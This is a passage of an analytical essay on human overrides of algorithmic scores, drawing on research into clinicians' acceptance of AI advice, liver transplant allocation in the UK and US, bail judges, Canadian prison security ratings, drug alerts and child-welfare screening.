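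Clinicians would probably not keep rejecting advice at the same rate, though. Complacency, which also affects pilots and plant operators, would make them override correct advice less often and catch a smaller share of the errors. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted half of the wrong advice even though they had repeatedly seen the AI fail, so I expect people who rarely see a failure to accept more.

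Other differences suggest that doctors might reject wrong advice more often at work than in these experiments. Participants in most of these studies had only an image or a short text, so they lacked the private information that a doctor at work can gather. Doctors at work are also responsible for a real patient. Experimenters who plant errors may choose plausible ones, whereas some real failures are absurd enough for anyone to notice.

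Studies that leave an AI's errors at their natural rate usually find that clinicians benefit overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of these readings, and they gained accuracy more often than they lost it. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. If the AI's misses misled radiologists, its help with other cancers evidently offset the harm.

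But a good overall result can coexist with a low catch rate in a rare group. In the earlier example, a classifier is right for 60% of a group that makes up 1% of patients and for 95% of everyone else. A doctor who sees 1,000 patients would see about ten from the group. The classifier would be wrong about four of them, and those four failures would be scattered among some 50 on other patients. Within the group, the advice would be wrong about as often as in many of these experiments. Overall, however, the doctor would have seen the system be right about 19 times out of 20, and none of the experiments in the table tested clinicians under those conditions.

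## What happens in hospitals when doctors can set a score aside?

In experiments on wrong advice, clinicians are usually free to reject the advice. Hospitals, however, have rules about who may set a score aside, and those rules can matter more than how vigilant anyone is. In liver transplantation, for example, the United Kingdom and the United States both rank waiting patients by formula, and both formulas gave misleading scores to people with liver cancer, but only the American system gave doctors a routine way to move a patient up the queue.

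### The Transplant Benefit Score

Until 2018, most donor livers in the UK went to the transplant centre in the donor's region, where doctors chose the recipient according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, then introduced a national scheme for livers from donors who have died of a brain injury. For each liver, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for every eligible adult on the list:

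TBS = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The five-year limit (about 1,826 days) works against younger patients because it excludes the decades that a 30-year-old might live after that. Among people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh, those aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, the figures were 861 and 1,573 days. So the older patients stood to gain about 1,300 days and the younger ones about 700, although the usual severity scores showed no difference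 between the groups.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned about this in 2015. The developers had chosen a five-year limit because longer follow-up data were not readily available. The limit also makes predicted survival after a transplant about the same for nearly everyone, so the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant.

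The age pattern in the ranking could be unfair even if the forecasts are right about the next five years, because the score leaves out most of what a young patient would gain. A doctor who objected to a young patient's rank might be disputing the goal of the scheme as much as the forecast.

### Longer predicted survival with cancer

The problem with liver cancer was closer to a plain error. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out predictions that made little medical sense. Narayanan and colleagues explain that if two patients differed only in that one had cancer, the score gave that patient a longer expected survival without a transplant. A longer expected survival means a lower score, and patients with cancer rarely got livers through the TBS in its first three years.

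The likely cause is that the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using two sources of data. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" therefore switched the patient to a different model. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable to someone reading its weights, unlike the rule about asthma that alarmed the pneumonia researchers. Someone had to run the same imaginary patients through both models to see the problem.

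NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that people with liver cancer made up 20% of adults joining the non-emergency list in the year before the scheme began, so they were not rare inputs. Yet the organisation did not update the score's estimates until October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. By contrast, an untested software change that altered the number of patients appearing in the rankings in September 2019 lasted eight days, presumably because a wrong number of names is easier to spot than a wrong order.

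Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's summary of their letter, posted under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of these patients lower priority, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical record should lengthen a patient's expected life without a transplant.

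They also argued that deaths on the waiting list had fallen, and the scheme's own evaluation supports this. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found significantly lower waiting-list mortality in the first two years and no harm to survival after transplants. Later results are more mixed. Depending on the year, between 6% and 12% of patients have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. National sharing of livers also began at the same time as the score, and could have saved lives under almost any sensible ranking. Total deaths can also fall even if some groups are treated worse.

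### What British doctors could do about it

A British doctor could refuse a liver for the top-ranked patient but could not give it to someone else, because the allocation policy lets a hospital accept a named offer only for the patient named in it. If the hospital declines, the liver goes to the next person in the ranking, who may be at another hospital. Narayanan and colleagues, citing a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation, describe a 31-year-old patient, Sarah Meredith, who found that her doctors could not override her score and that she could not appeal. She worked out how age affected her score with an online calculator that Harrison's team had built.

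So even a doctor who noticed the problem and knew better would have lacked the authority to act, which is the third step of an override. There were some ways around the ranking, but each was limited.

Doctors' most important way around the score was a separate supply of livers. When a donor is declared dead because the heart has stopped, rather than because of brain death, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a 2025 statement by a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a rare bile duct disease, describes these livers as a lifeline for some patients because doctors could use them to make up for the disadvantage in the national ranking. But they accounted for only about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. They also roughly double the risk that the transplanted liver will fail,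 so if doctors used them to help patients whom the score had underrated, those patients got a riskier liver.

There was also an appeals panel, which decided whether patients who did not meet the criteria for the waiting list could still join it. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*, by Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026), covers 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote but may not vote on its own case, and approval normally takes four votes. The panel approved 128 appeals, or 86%. Approval put the patient on the list but gave no extra priority in the ranking.

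These exceptions seem to have been justified. Of the 95 adults who got a transplant after a successful appeal, 90% were alive five years later, compared with about 85% of transplant patients in general. The 95 were fairly young, with a median age of 39, which probably helped. The figures can't show how many refusals were mistakes, because none of the 19 adults the panel turned down received a transplant.

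For about 15 weeks in 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, doctors had discretion they normally lacked. When a centre was offered an organ for a named patient, it could consider the organ for any of its patients. Surgeons performed 140 non-emergency adult transplants in this period. It would be hard to tell whether doctors chose better than the score by comparing these weeks with other months, because the pandemic changed so much else.

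The scheme handles unusual patients without scoring or discretion. People with *variant syndromes*, conditions that justify a transplant although the usual signs of liver failure may be absent, make up between 5% and 10% of adults joining the non-emergency list each year. Each liver that reaches this stage has a 10% chance, decided by a random draw, of going to these patients rather than to everyone else. The program then ranks the patients with variant syndromes by waiting time. This crude method guarantees them a share of the livers without relying on a formula to predict survival for conditions on which there is little data. It works only for conditions that somebody has already recognised as unsuitable for the score.

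Change has been slow. After the 2022 update, the organisation stopped counting hospital inpatient status in the non-cancer formulas in May 2023. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), patient charities jointly asked for the algorithm to be peer reviewed and openly published. According to PSC Support, a draft of the official review that September recommended a score based on need, extra points for certain diagnoses, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. The British Liver Trust notes that most national schemes already rank patients by need. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the score's critics, would help lead the changes.

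### MELD and its exceptions

American hospitals have ranked liver patients by need since 2002, using the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, give the original formula:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises as the liver fails to clear waste, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. If all three equal 1, their logarithms are zero and the patient scores about 6, the lowest possible. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 10 and an INR of 2 scores about 30, out of a maximum of 40.

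The formula does not account for tumours, which makes early liver cancer a broken-leg case in Meehl's sense. A patient's liver can work well and their score can stay near the minimum while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to be worthwhile. Some rarer conditions are also broken-leg cases. In hepatopulmonary syndrome, for example, liver disease affects the blood vessels of the lungs and leaves the patient short of oxygen, which none of the three tests measures.

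A hospital can ask for an *exception*, which replaces the calculated score with a higher one. OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, from the network that sets American transplant policy, says that a national board of liver specialists and surgeons reviews these requests, which regional boards did before 2019. OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) explains that most exception scores are now tied to the median score at which patients receive transplants near the donor's hospital. Patients with liver cancer qualify for standard points if their tumors are within set limits of size and number, so a second rule, rather than a doctor's judgement about the individual, decides the exception for most of these patients.

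*Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence on whether the exceptions were justified. It estimated how much life American patients gained from transplants between 2010 and 2019, again over five years, and compared patients without cancer to patients whose cancer was within the standard limits when they joined the list.

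| | Without cancer | Cancer within standard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Median score at transplant, from blood tests alone | 27 | 13 |
| Life gained by patients scoring 14 to 17 | 1.07 years | 1.60 years |
| Life gained by all transplanted patients | 2.30 years | 1.19 years |

The second row supports the doctors. Among patients with the same blood-test score, those with cancer gained about half a year more, because they would have died sooner without a transplant. MELD really did understate their risk. The third row shows that the correction went too far. Exceptions let patients with cancer receive transplants while their livers still worked fairly well, and on average each liver added about half as much life as it did for a patient without cancer. Some of those livers could have gone to people in more immediate danger. (The comparison depends on modelled survival, and a longer time limit could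 change it.)

The same seems to be true of exceptions for rarer conditions. In *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes*, Massie, Caffo and colleagues (2011) studied almost 89,000 American candidates from 2002 to 2010, comparing patients who had exceptions with patients who had the same priority from their blood tests. The odds of dying on the waiting list were 0.47 times as high for those with cancer exceptions and 0.43 times as high for those with other exceptions. If the higher scores had matched the patients' real risk, both figures would have been close to 1. Many of these patients did need more points than the formula gave them, so the exceptions were not all false overrides. But the patients got too many points, which means the overrides failed at the last step, choosing the right alternative.

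Standard points also hide a subgroup of cancer patients who need transplants more urgently. *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) points out that American policy gives all eligible cancer patients the same priority, regardless of tumour biology. Patients with aggressive tumours therefore drop off the list more often than the others. A board that raises every cancer patient's score by the same rule corrects the average but leaves the most urgent patients' scores too low.

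The alternative to making an exception is to correct the formula. Women tend to have less muscle and so less creatinine, which made their MELD scores lower than those of equally sick men. In 2023 the network adopted a version that adds 1.33 points for women, along with other changes. Dale and colleagues review early work estimating that this version would prevent at least 20 waiting-list deaths a year. Patients can benefit from the correction without a doctor noticing a problem, but it was possible only because the data included enough women to measure the gap.

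The evidence from the UK and the US doesn't settle whether doctors should have more discretion. Doctors in the UK had almost no power over the ranking, and a serious error lasted for years. US doctors could act on what they knew, but patients with exceptions gained an advantage over equally urgent patients without them. The US problem was at least easier to measure, because the records show both the formula's score and the score that replaced it.

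### A score that predicted costs

Transplant doctors knew that cancer mattered and that MELD left it out, but doctors are less able to correct a score when they don't know what is wrong with it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. A large American hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, their doctors received the score and some background information and considered whether to enrol them.

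The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient's care cost about $1,800 a year less than a White patient's, so the score could be accurate about costs and still understate the needs of Black patients. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

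Doctors corrected only a little of this. About 19% of the patients who enrolled were Black. The researchers estimated that the share would have been about 18% if enrolment had followed the score alone, and about 27% if it had followed a prediction of chronic illness. By that measure, doctors closed roughly a tenth of the gap. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mix of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

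Black patients made up only about 12% of this hospital's sample, but they were not rare inputs. The algorithm had plenty of data about them, and doctors saw them regularly, which makes the result more discouraging for rare groups. The doctors had private information about their patients' health, and some probably used it to enrol people the score had underrated. But they saw one patient at a time, whereas the researchers found the bias by comparing nearly 50,000 people. Doctors also received no referrals for patients who scored below the 55th percentile, which limited what they could do for those patients.

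### Drug alerts

Doctors override prescribing software far more often than they override transplant rankings. The software shows an alert when a prescription breaks one of its rules, for example because the patient has a recorded allergy, two drugs may interact, or the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert and carry on. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts.

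A high dismissal rate could mean that doctors are good at recognising useless alerts, or that they have stopped reading them. To find out which, someone has to review the dismissals. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) did this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, using 157,483 alerts from American clinics. Doctors had dismissed 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of the dismissals appropriate. By that estimate, doctors dismissed about 28 of every 100 alerts appropriately and about 25 inappropriately.

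The totals conceal a striking difference between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Dismissed | Dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors dismissed allergy warnings and kidney warnings almost equally often. They were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy warnings, perhaps because many records list old or mild reactions to drugs the patient has since tolerated, but nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

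The reviewers judged from records, and another reviewer might disagree with some of their verdicts. But harm does seem to follow more often when this kind of review finds a dismissal inappropriate. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 dismissed alerts and judged 82% of the dismissals appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate dismissals and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

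Even a careful review of dismissed alerts can't show what share of the software's failures doctors catch. It leaves out the alerts that doctors obeyed, some of which were wrong and led them to withhold a useful drug. It also leaves out dangerous prescriptions that triggered no alert. These failures matter most for patients with rare conditions, because the software has rules only for the dangers its designers thought of. A doctor who catches one changes the prescription without dismissing an alert, so override statistics don't count it.

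## Do judges and prison staff improve on a risk score by overruling it?

When a judge jails a defendant despite a recommendation to release them, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come to court. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that the data show an outcome only for people who got one of the two decisions. Dismissed drug alerts don't have this problem, because a reviewer can find out what happened to the patient.

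### The outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or get arrested again. If the court instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, most of the decisions would be the same. But it would jail ten people whom the judge released, including three of the 12 who missed court or were arrested again, and it would release ten whom the judge jailed.

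Outcomes are known for 70 of the score's 80 releases, and nine of those 70 failed. If none of the other ten would have failed, the score's failure rate is 11%. If all ten would have, it is 24%. The judge chose better than the score only if more than three of those ten would have failed, and the court's records can't show whether they would.

An analyst could guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released by looking at released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. But the judge may have jailed the defendant for a good reason that the record lacks, such as a threat to a witness, and then the defendant was riskier than the people used for comparison. By relying on the guess, the analyst would be assuming that the judge had no such private information, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

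Courts that assign cases by rota offer a way around this problem. Defendants get whichever judge is on duty, so over many cases the judges see similar people. If one judge released every low-scoring defendant, the failure rate among them would be a fair estimate for all low-scoring defendants, including those other judges jailed. Few judges release that many, but a researcher can extrapolate from how failure rates change as judges release more people. If 12% of low-scoring defendants fail under judges who release 80% of them, and 13% fail under judges who release 90%, extending the trend in a straight line gives an estimate of 14% for releasing them all.

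### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool is a point scale based on age, criminal record and current charges. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. About 16% of defendants score a 6 for new arrest, and the tool recommends detaining them.

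The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. An override can mean that the judge disagrees with the tool about who is risky, or only that the judge wants to release more or fewer people. To isolate the first, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

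Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again, and both rates cover only released defendants. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but always releases the people with the lowest scores gets a zero. A positive number means the judge's choices made things worse.

The average was +2.4 percentage points, against an overall misconduct rate of about 16%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, with a margin of error from about 78% to 100%. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error is wide, from roughly 42% to 97%.

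Doing worse than chance would mean that the judges jailed safer people than they released, and the study's other figures suggest they did. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% is very uncertain, because a small error in the 14.7% becomes a large one when it is attributed to the 17% who stayed in jail.

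Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, but by the same figures the number of misconduct cases would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

The result assumes that the researchers extended the trend line correctly and that the judges were pursuing the goal the researchers measured. The first assumption seems fairly safe. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Without the quasi-random assignment, best- and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants put the share anywhere from 0% to 98%. The second assumption is more reasonable here than in most courts because the law lets these judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar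 when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes.

### What separated the better judges

A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the difference between judges was not just luck. But it was hard to tell from a judge's background who would do well. Experience, politics and legal training made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one such result could easily be chance.

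The better judges overrode the tool at least as often as the others. They also treated the facts that the tool uses, such as age and prior arrests, in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training one model per group to imitate its release decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have improved by applying their usual habits more consistently.

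The researchers conclude that the better judges made good use of information the tool ignores, while the weaker ones mostly added noise. The judges usually decide before the hearing, from a written report that contains this information. Compared with the better judges, weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, although such notes did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

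The weaker judges also seemed to overreact to dramatic events. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over that judge's next four shifts before recovering. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. The fall was 5.6 points for the weaker judges, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white ones.

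This explanation of the difference is less certain than the difference itself. Based on the published margins of error, the gap between the two groups' reactions to violent cases falls just short of statistical significance. The details the researchers coded from the written reports explain almost none of the better judges' 1.5-point advantage over the tool, so nobody has yet identified what those judges noticed. The better judges also ordered supervision and drug treatment more often, while weaker judges more often set money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the advantage came from changing what defendants did rather than from predicting it.

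### Why the bail study can't settle the question for rare defendants

The study is strong evidence that, for most of these judges, overriding the tool did harm overall. Most judges also did worse than the tool within each large group the researchers checked, defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. The study does not show whether the same is true for kinds of defendants who were rare in the tool's data.

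A judge could be excellent with such defendants and still look bad overall. The average judge in the study had about 600 cases, so a group that makes up 1% of defendants would account for about six. If the judge's overrides cut that group's misconduct rate from 40% to 20%, the judge's overall rate would improve by about 0.2 points, which is too small to notice next to an average shortfall of 2.4. The method can't be applied to the six cases alone, because it needs many judges who each handled many similar defendants.

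The court also gave its judges little chance to find the rare, decisive facts that a risk score misses. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, the judge typically asked the defendant nothing, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Judges who hear more might do better on unusual cases, but they would also hear more irrelevant details, which led the weaker judges in this study to make mistakes.

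### A prison scale built on men

Canada's federal prisons offer evidence on a group that really was missing from a tool's data. Every new prisoner gets a rating on the Custody Rating Scale, a point scale that recommends minimum, medium or maximum security. Its developers built it more than 30 years ago from a sample of men. Women now make up about 8% of admissions and Indigenous women about 3%. (It was not one of the five tools in *Ewert v. Canada*, although the same prison service uses it.)

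The scale has two parts. The first uses five items, including escape history and alcohol or drug use, to estimate how a prisoner will behave in prison. The second uses seven items, including past convictions and sentence length, to estimate the danger to the public. A prisoner qualifies for minimum security with at most 85 points on the first part and at most 63 on the second. Age counts in both parts. On the second, a prisoner can get up to 30 points for age at first admission to a federal prison, almost half the points needed to rule out minimum security.

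A parole officer then makes a separate assessment and recommends a security level, and a manager normally makes the final decision. The choice affects more than living conditions, because people who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) examined admissions from April 2018 to December 2021 and found that staff had overridden 30% of the scale's ratings, almost half of them upwards. The direction depended on who the prisoner was:

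| | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minimum ratings raised | 53% | 27% |
| Men's minimum ratings raised | 46% | 33% |
| Medium ratings lowered | 10% | 19% |

Most overrides for Black prisoners went down, so the staff were not simply harsher towards every minority.

The gap alone doesn't show that the overrides were wrong, since staff may have known things about these women that the scale did not measure. The auditors looked at 20 files in which staff had raised an Indigenous prisoner's level, citing security risk. None showed that staff had considered whether culturally appropriate options, such as work with an Elder, could reduce the risk, although the prison service's policy required this. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, in *Systemic Barriers* (2023), that missing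 paperwork doesn't prove that staff hadn't considered these options. However, the prison service had not been checking whether they did.

### Did raising the rating make it more accurate?

In *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders*, prison service researchers McKendy, Woodard and Keown (2023) compared the Custody Rating Scale's ratings with staff's final decisions. They followed 708 Indigenous women who began new sentences between 2013 and 2019. Staff raised 39% of the minimum-security ratings and lowered almost half of the maximum-security ones.

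On paper, the overrides worked. The scale's AUC for predicting whether a woman would be involved in an incident in prison was 0.64, and the AUC of the final security level was 0.71. For disciplinary charges, the figures were 0.68 and 0.73. The women whose ratings staff had changed also seemed to belong where staff put them:

| Scale's rating | Final level | Involved in an incident | Found guilty of a disciplinary charge |
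|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Minimum | 43% | 31% |
| Minimum | Medium | 74% | 64% |
| Medium | Minimum | 42% | 37% |
| Medium | Medium | 80% | 79% |

McKendy and colleagues take this as evidence of effective professional judgement, and it might be. The staff had interviewed the women and had other assessments available, and the women whose ratings they raised scored worse on those assessments than the women they left at minimum.

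But the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the override itself may have caused the outcome. This differs from the bail court, where the override hides the outcome. A woman whom staff move up to medium security lives among different people and under different rules, so she may get into more trouble, or have more of it recorded, than she would have at minimum. The study also counted incidents in which the woman was the victim, so an assault on a woman whom staff had moved up would have counted in favour of moving her up.

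One check is to look at outcomes after the women left prison, when the security level could no longer affect them so directly. The final level no longer predicted better than the scale. The AUC for having parole or another conditional release revoked was 0.59 for the scale and 0.58 for the final level. McKendy and colleagues object that the scale is meant to predict behaviour in prison, not in the community. That is a fair objection, so this result weakens the case for the overrides without refuting it. Results for a separate group of 290 women who had returned to prison after a failed release also give the overrides little support. Staff raised 73% of that group's minimum ratings, and the final level predicted disciplinary charges no better than the scale did.

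A convincing test would use the bail study's method. Some parole officers presumably raise ratings more readily than others. If prisons assigned new arrivals to officers roughly at random, researchers could compare similar women who were placed at different levels because different officers assessed them.

### What "valid" means for the scale

The prison service's studies have largely supported the scale itself. Barnum and Gobeil (2012), in *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for aboriginal and non-aboriginal women offenders*, found no evidence that it rated Indigenous women too high. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) concluded that it still predicts behaviour for Indigenous men. *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* concluded the same for Black men, for whom nobody had tested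 the scale before the audit.

These results are reassuring about only one kind of failure, poor ranking, because that is all an AUC measures. If the scale gave every Indigenous woman ten points too many, the AUC of the points would stay the same, but some women would cross the cutoff for medium security. To detect that error, researchers have to check whether women from different groups who get the same rating later behave alike.

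If the ratings were too high for Indigenous women, the staff's upward overrides would have made the error worse. If the ratings were about right, the overrides still need a justification, which the records mostly lack. In a parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca, one speaker complained that the prison service had never developed its tools from the ground up for Indigenous people, although it had done so for women when it made a new reclassification tool.

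Several changes since the audit concern how staff use the scale. The prison service now requires more senior managers to oversee overrides for Indigenous prisoners, and it told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that each region would report how often staff override the ratings and why. According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview*, the service was developing a guide by 2023–24 to help staff consider Indigenous prisoners' histories and strengths. Since January 2026, *Interim Policy bulletin 730* has required staff to hold a case conference at least every six months with each woman in maximum security. These conferences give more chances to correct a placement that was wrong or has become wrong, whether it came from the scale or an override.

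### Supervision and sex offences

Probation officers face a similar choice when they decide how closely to supervise someone. People convicted of sex offences are a small share of their caseload, and a general risk scale often rates them low because many are older and have short criminal records.

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten studied overrides by American federal probation officers in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016). Officers changed a fairly small share of the risk ratings, almost always upwards, and especially often for people convicted of sex offences. The changed ratings predicted new arrests less well than the original ones. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo found in 2012 that officers in Ontario also overrode the risk scale more often for people convicted of sex offences, and that the overrides made its predictions worse.

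Meehl asked for this count, and in this group the people who claimed to see exceptions did worse than the formula. One reason may be that many of these overrides were based on a person's offence category, rather than on a fact about that one person, such as a broken leg. Federal policy let officers raise the level of people in certain categories, including sex offenders, so an officer could do so without having learned anything about the person that the scale had missed. If a scale underrates a whole category, it is better to change the scale, because the change can be tested.

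This evidence doesn't fully show whether an override was justified, though. An officer may raise the risk level of a man convicted of a sex offence to watch him more closely, because a new offence could be so serious, even if the officer thinks he is unlikely to be arrested for anything. Closer supervision may also prevent some offences, which would make a justified override look mistaken.

### Overrides that pursue another goal

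Whether such an override is an error depends on what the officer was trying to do. Angelova and colleagues could treat accuracy as the standard because bail judges in their city have only one lawful goal. They point out that sentencing judges may weigh several goals.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia, who see a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), they found that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, even though these defendants are among the most likely to reoffend. They found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and this leniency seems to be part of the reason.

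The Virginia judges may not have misjudged anyone's risk. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame for what they do. Suppose a 20-year-old has a predicted 40% risk of reoffending and a 45-year-old has a 20% risk, and the judge gives both the same sentence. A study that assumes public safety is the only goal would count this as a mistake, even though the judge might accept both numbers and still think the sentences fair.

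If a person would still override a score they were certain was right, the override is a choice about values and doesn't belong in a count of catches and false overrides. In this example, the override still leads to some extra crime, and a court that knows how much can decide whether leniency is worth it.

Almost any bad override can be defended afterwards as serving some other goal. Angelova and colleagues checked one such defence, that the weaker judges had given up accuracy for racial fairness. If that were true, those judges should have had smaller racial gaps in release than the better judges, but they tended to have larger ones.

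Canadian law requires prison staff to consider how dispossession and family trauma have affected an Indigenous prisoner. Since 2019, staff may use this history only to lower the assessed risk or leave it unchanged. Concern for this history could therefore justify some downward overrides even if they made the ratings less accurate. But staff also raised more than half of Indigenous women's minimum-security ratings, and they can defend those overrides only by showing that the women were more dangerous than the scale indicated.

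## Why did child-welfare screeners catch wrong scores when police missed wrong face matches?

Courts seldom learn which of their risk scores were wrong. The database fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, however, let De-Arteaga and colleagues identify the wrong scores there and see how screeners responded. They examined 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months, August 2016 to December 2017. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse, because screeners had no decision to make.

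### Wrong scores at the hotline

The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but chose different kinds of reports. Among reports whose correct score would earn the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also did not follow many of the wrong scores. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have been mandatory at roughly the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

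Screeners were better at spotting understated risk than overstated risk. They investigated 60% of the reports with understated scores and 30% of other reports with similar displayed scores, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 if the first group counts as catches and the second as false overrides. They dropped 43% of the reports that should not have had the mandatory label, compared with 34% of all reports with the label, which gives a d′ only a little above 0.2. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the 34% includes the mistaken labels. Dropping a labelled report required a supervisor's approval, and dropping the wrong one may leave a child in danger, so some screeners probably had doubts but investigated anyway.

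Social workers' findings from their visits to families also support the screeners' decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score understated the risk and for 15% of the others. The support is only partial because nobody visited the families whose reports the screeners dropped.

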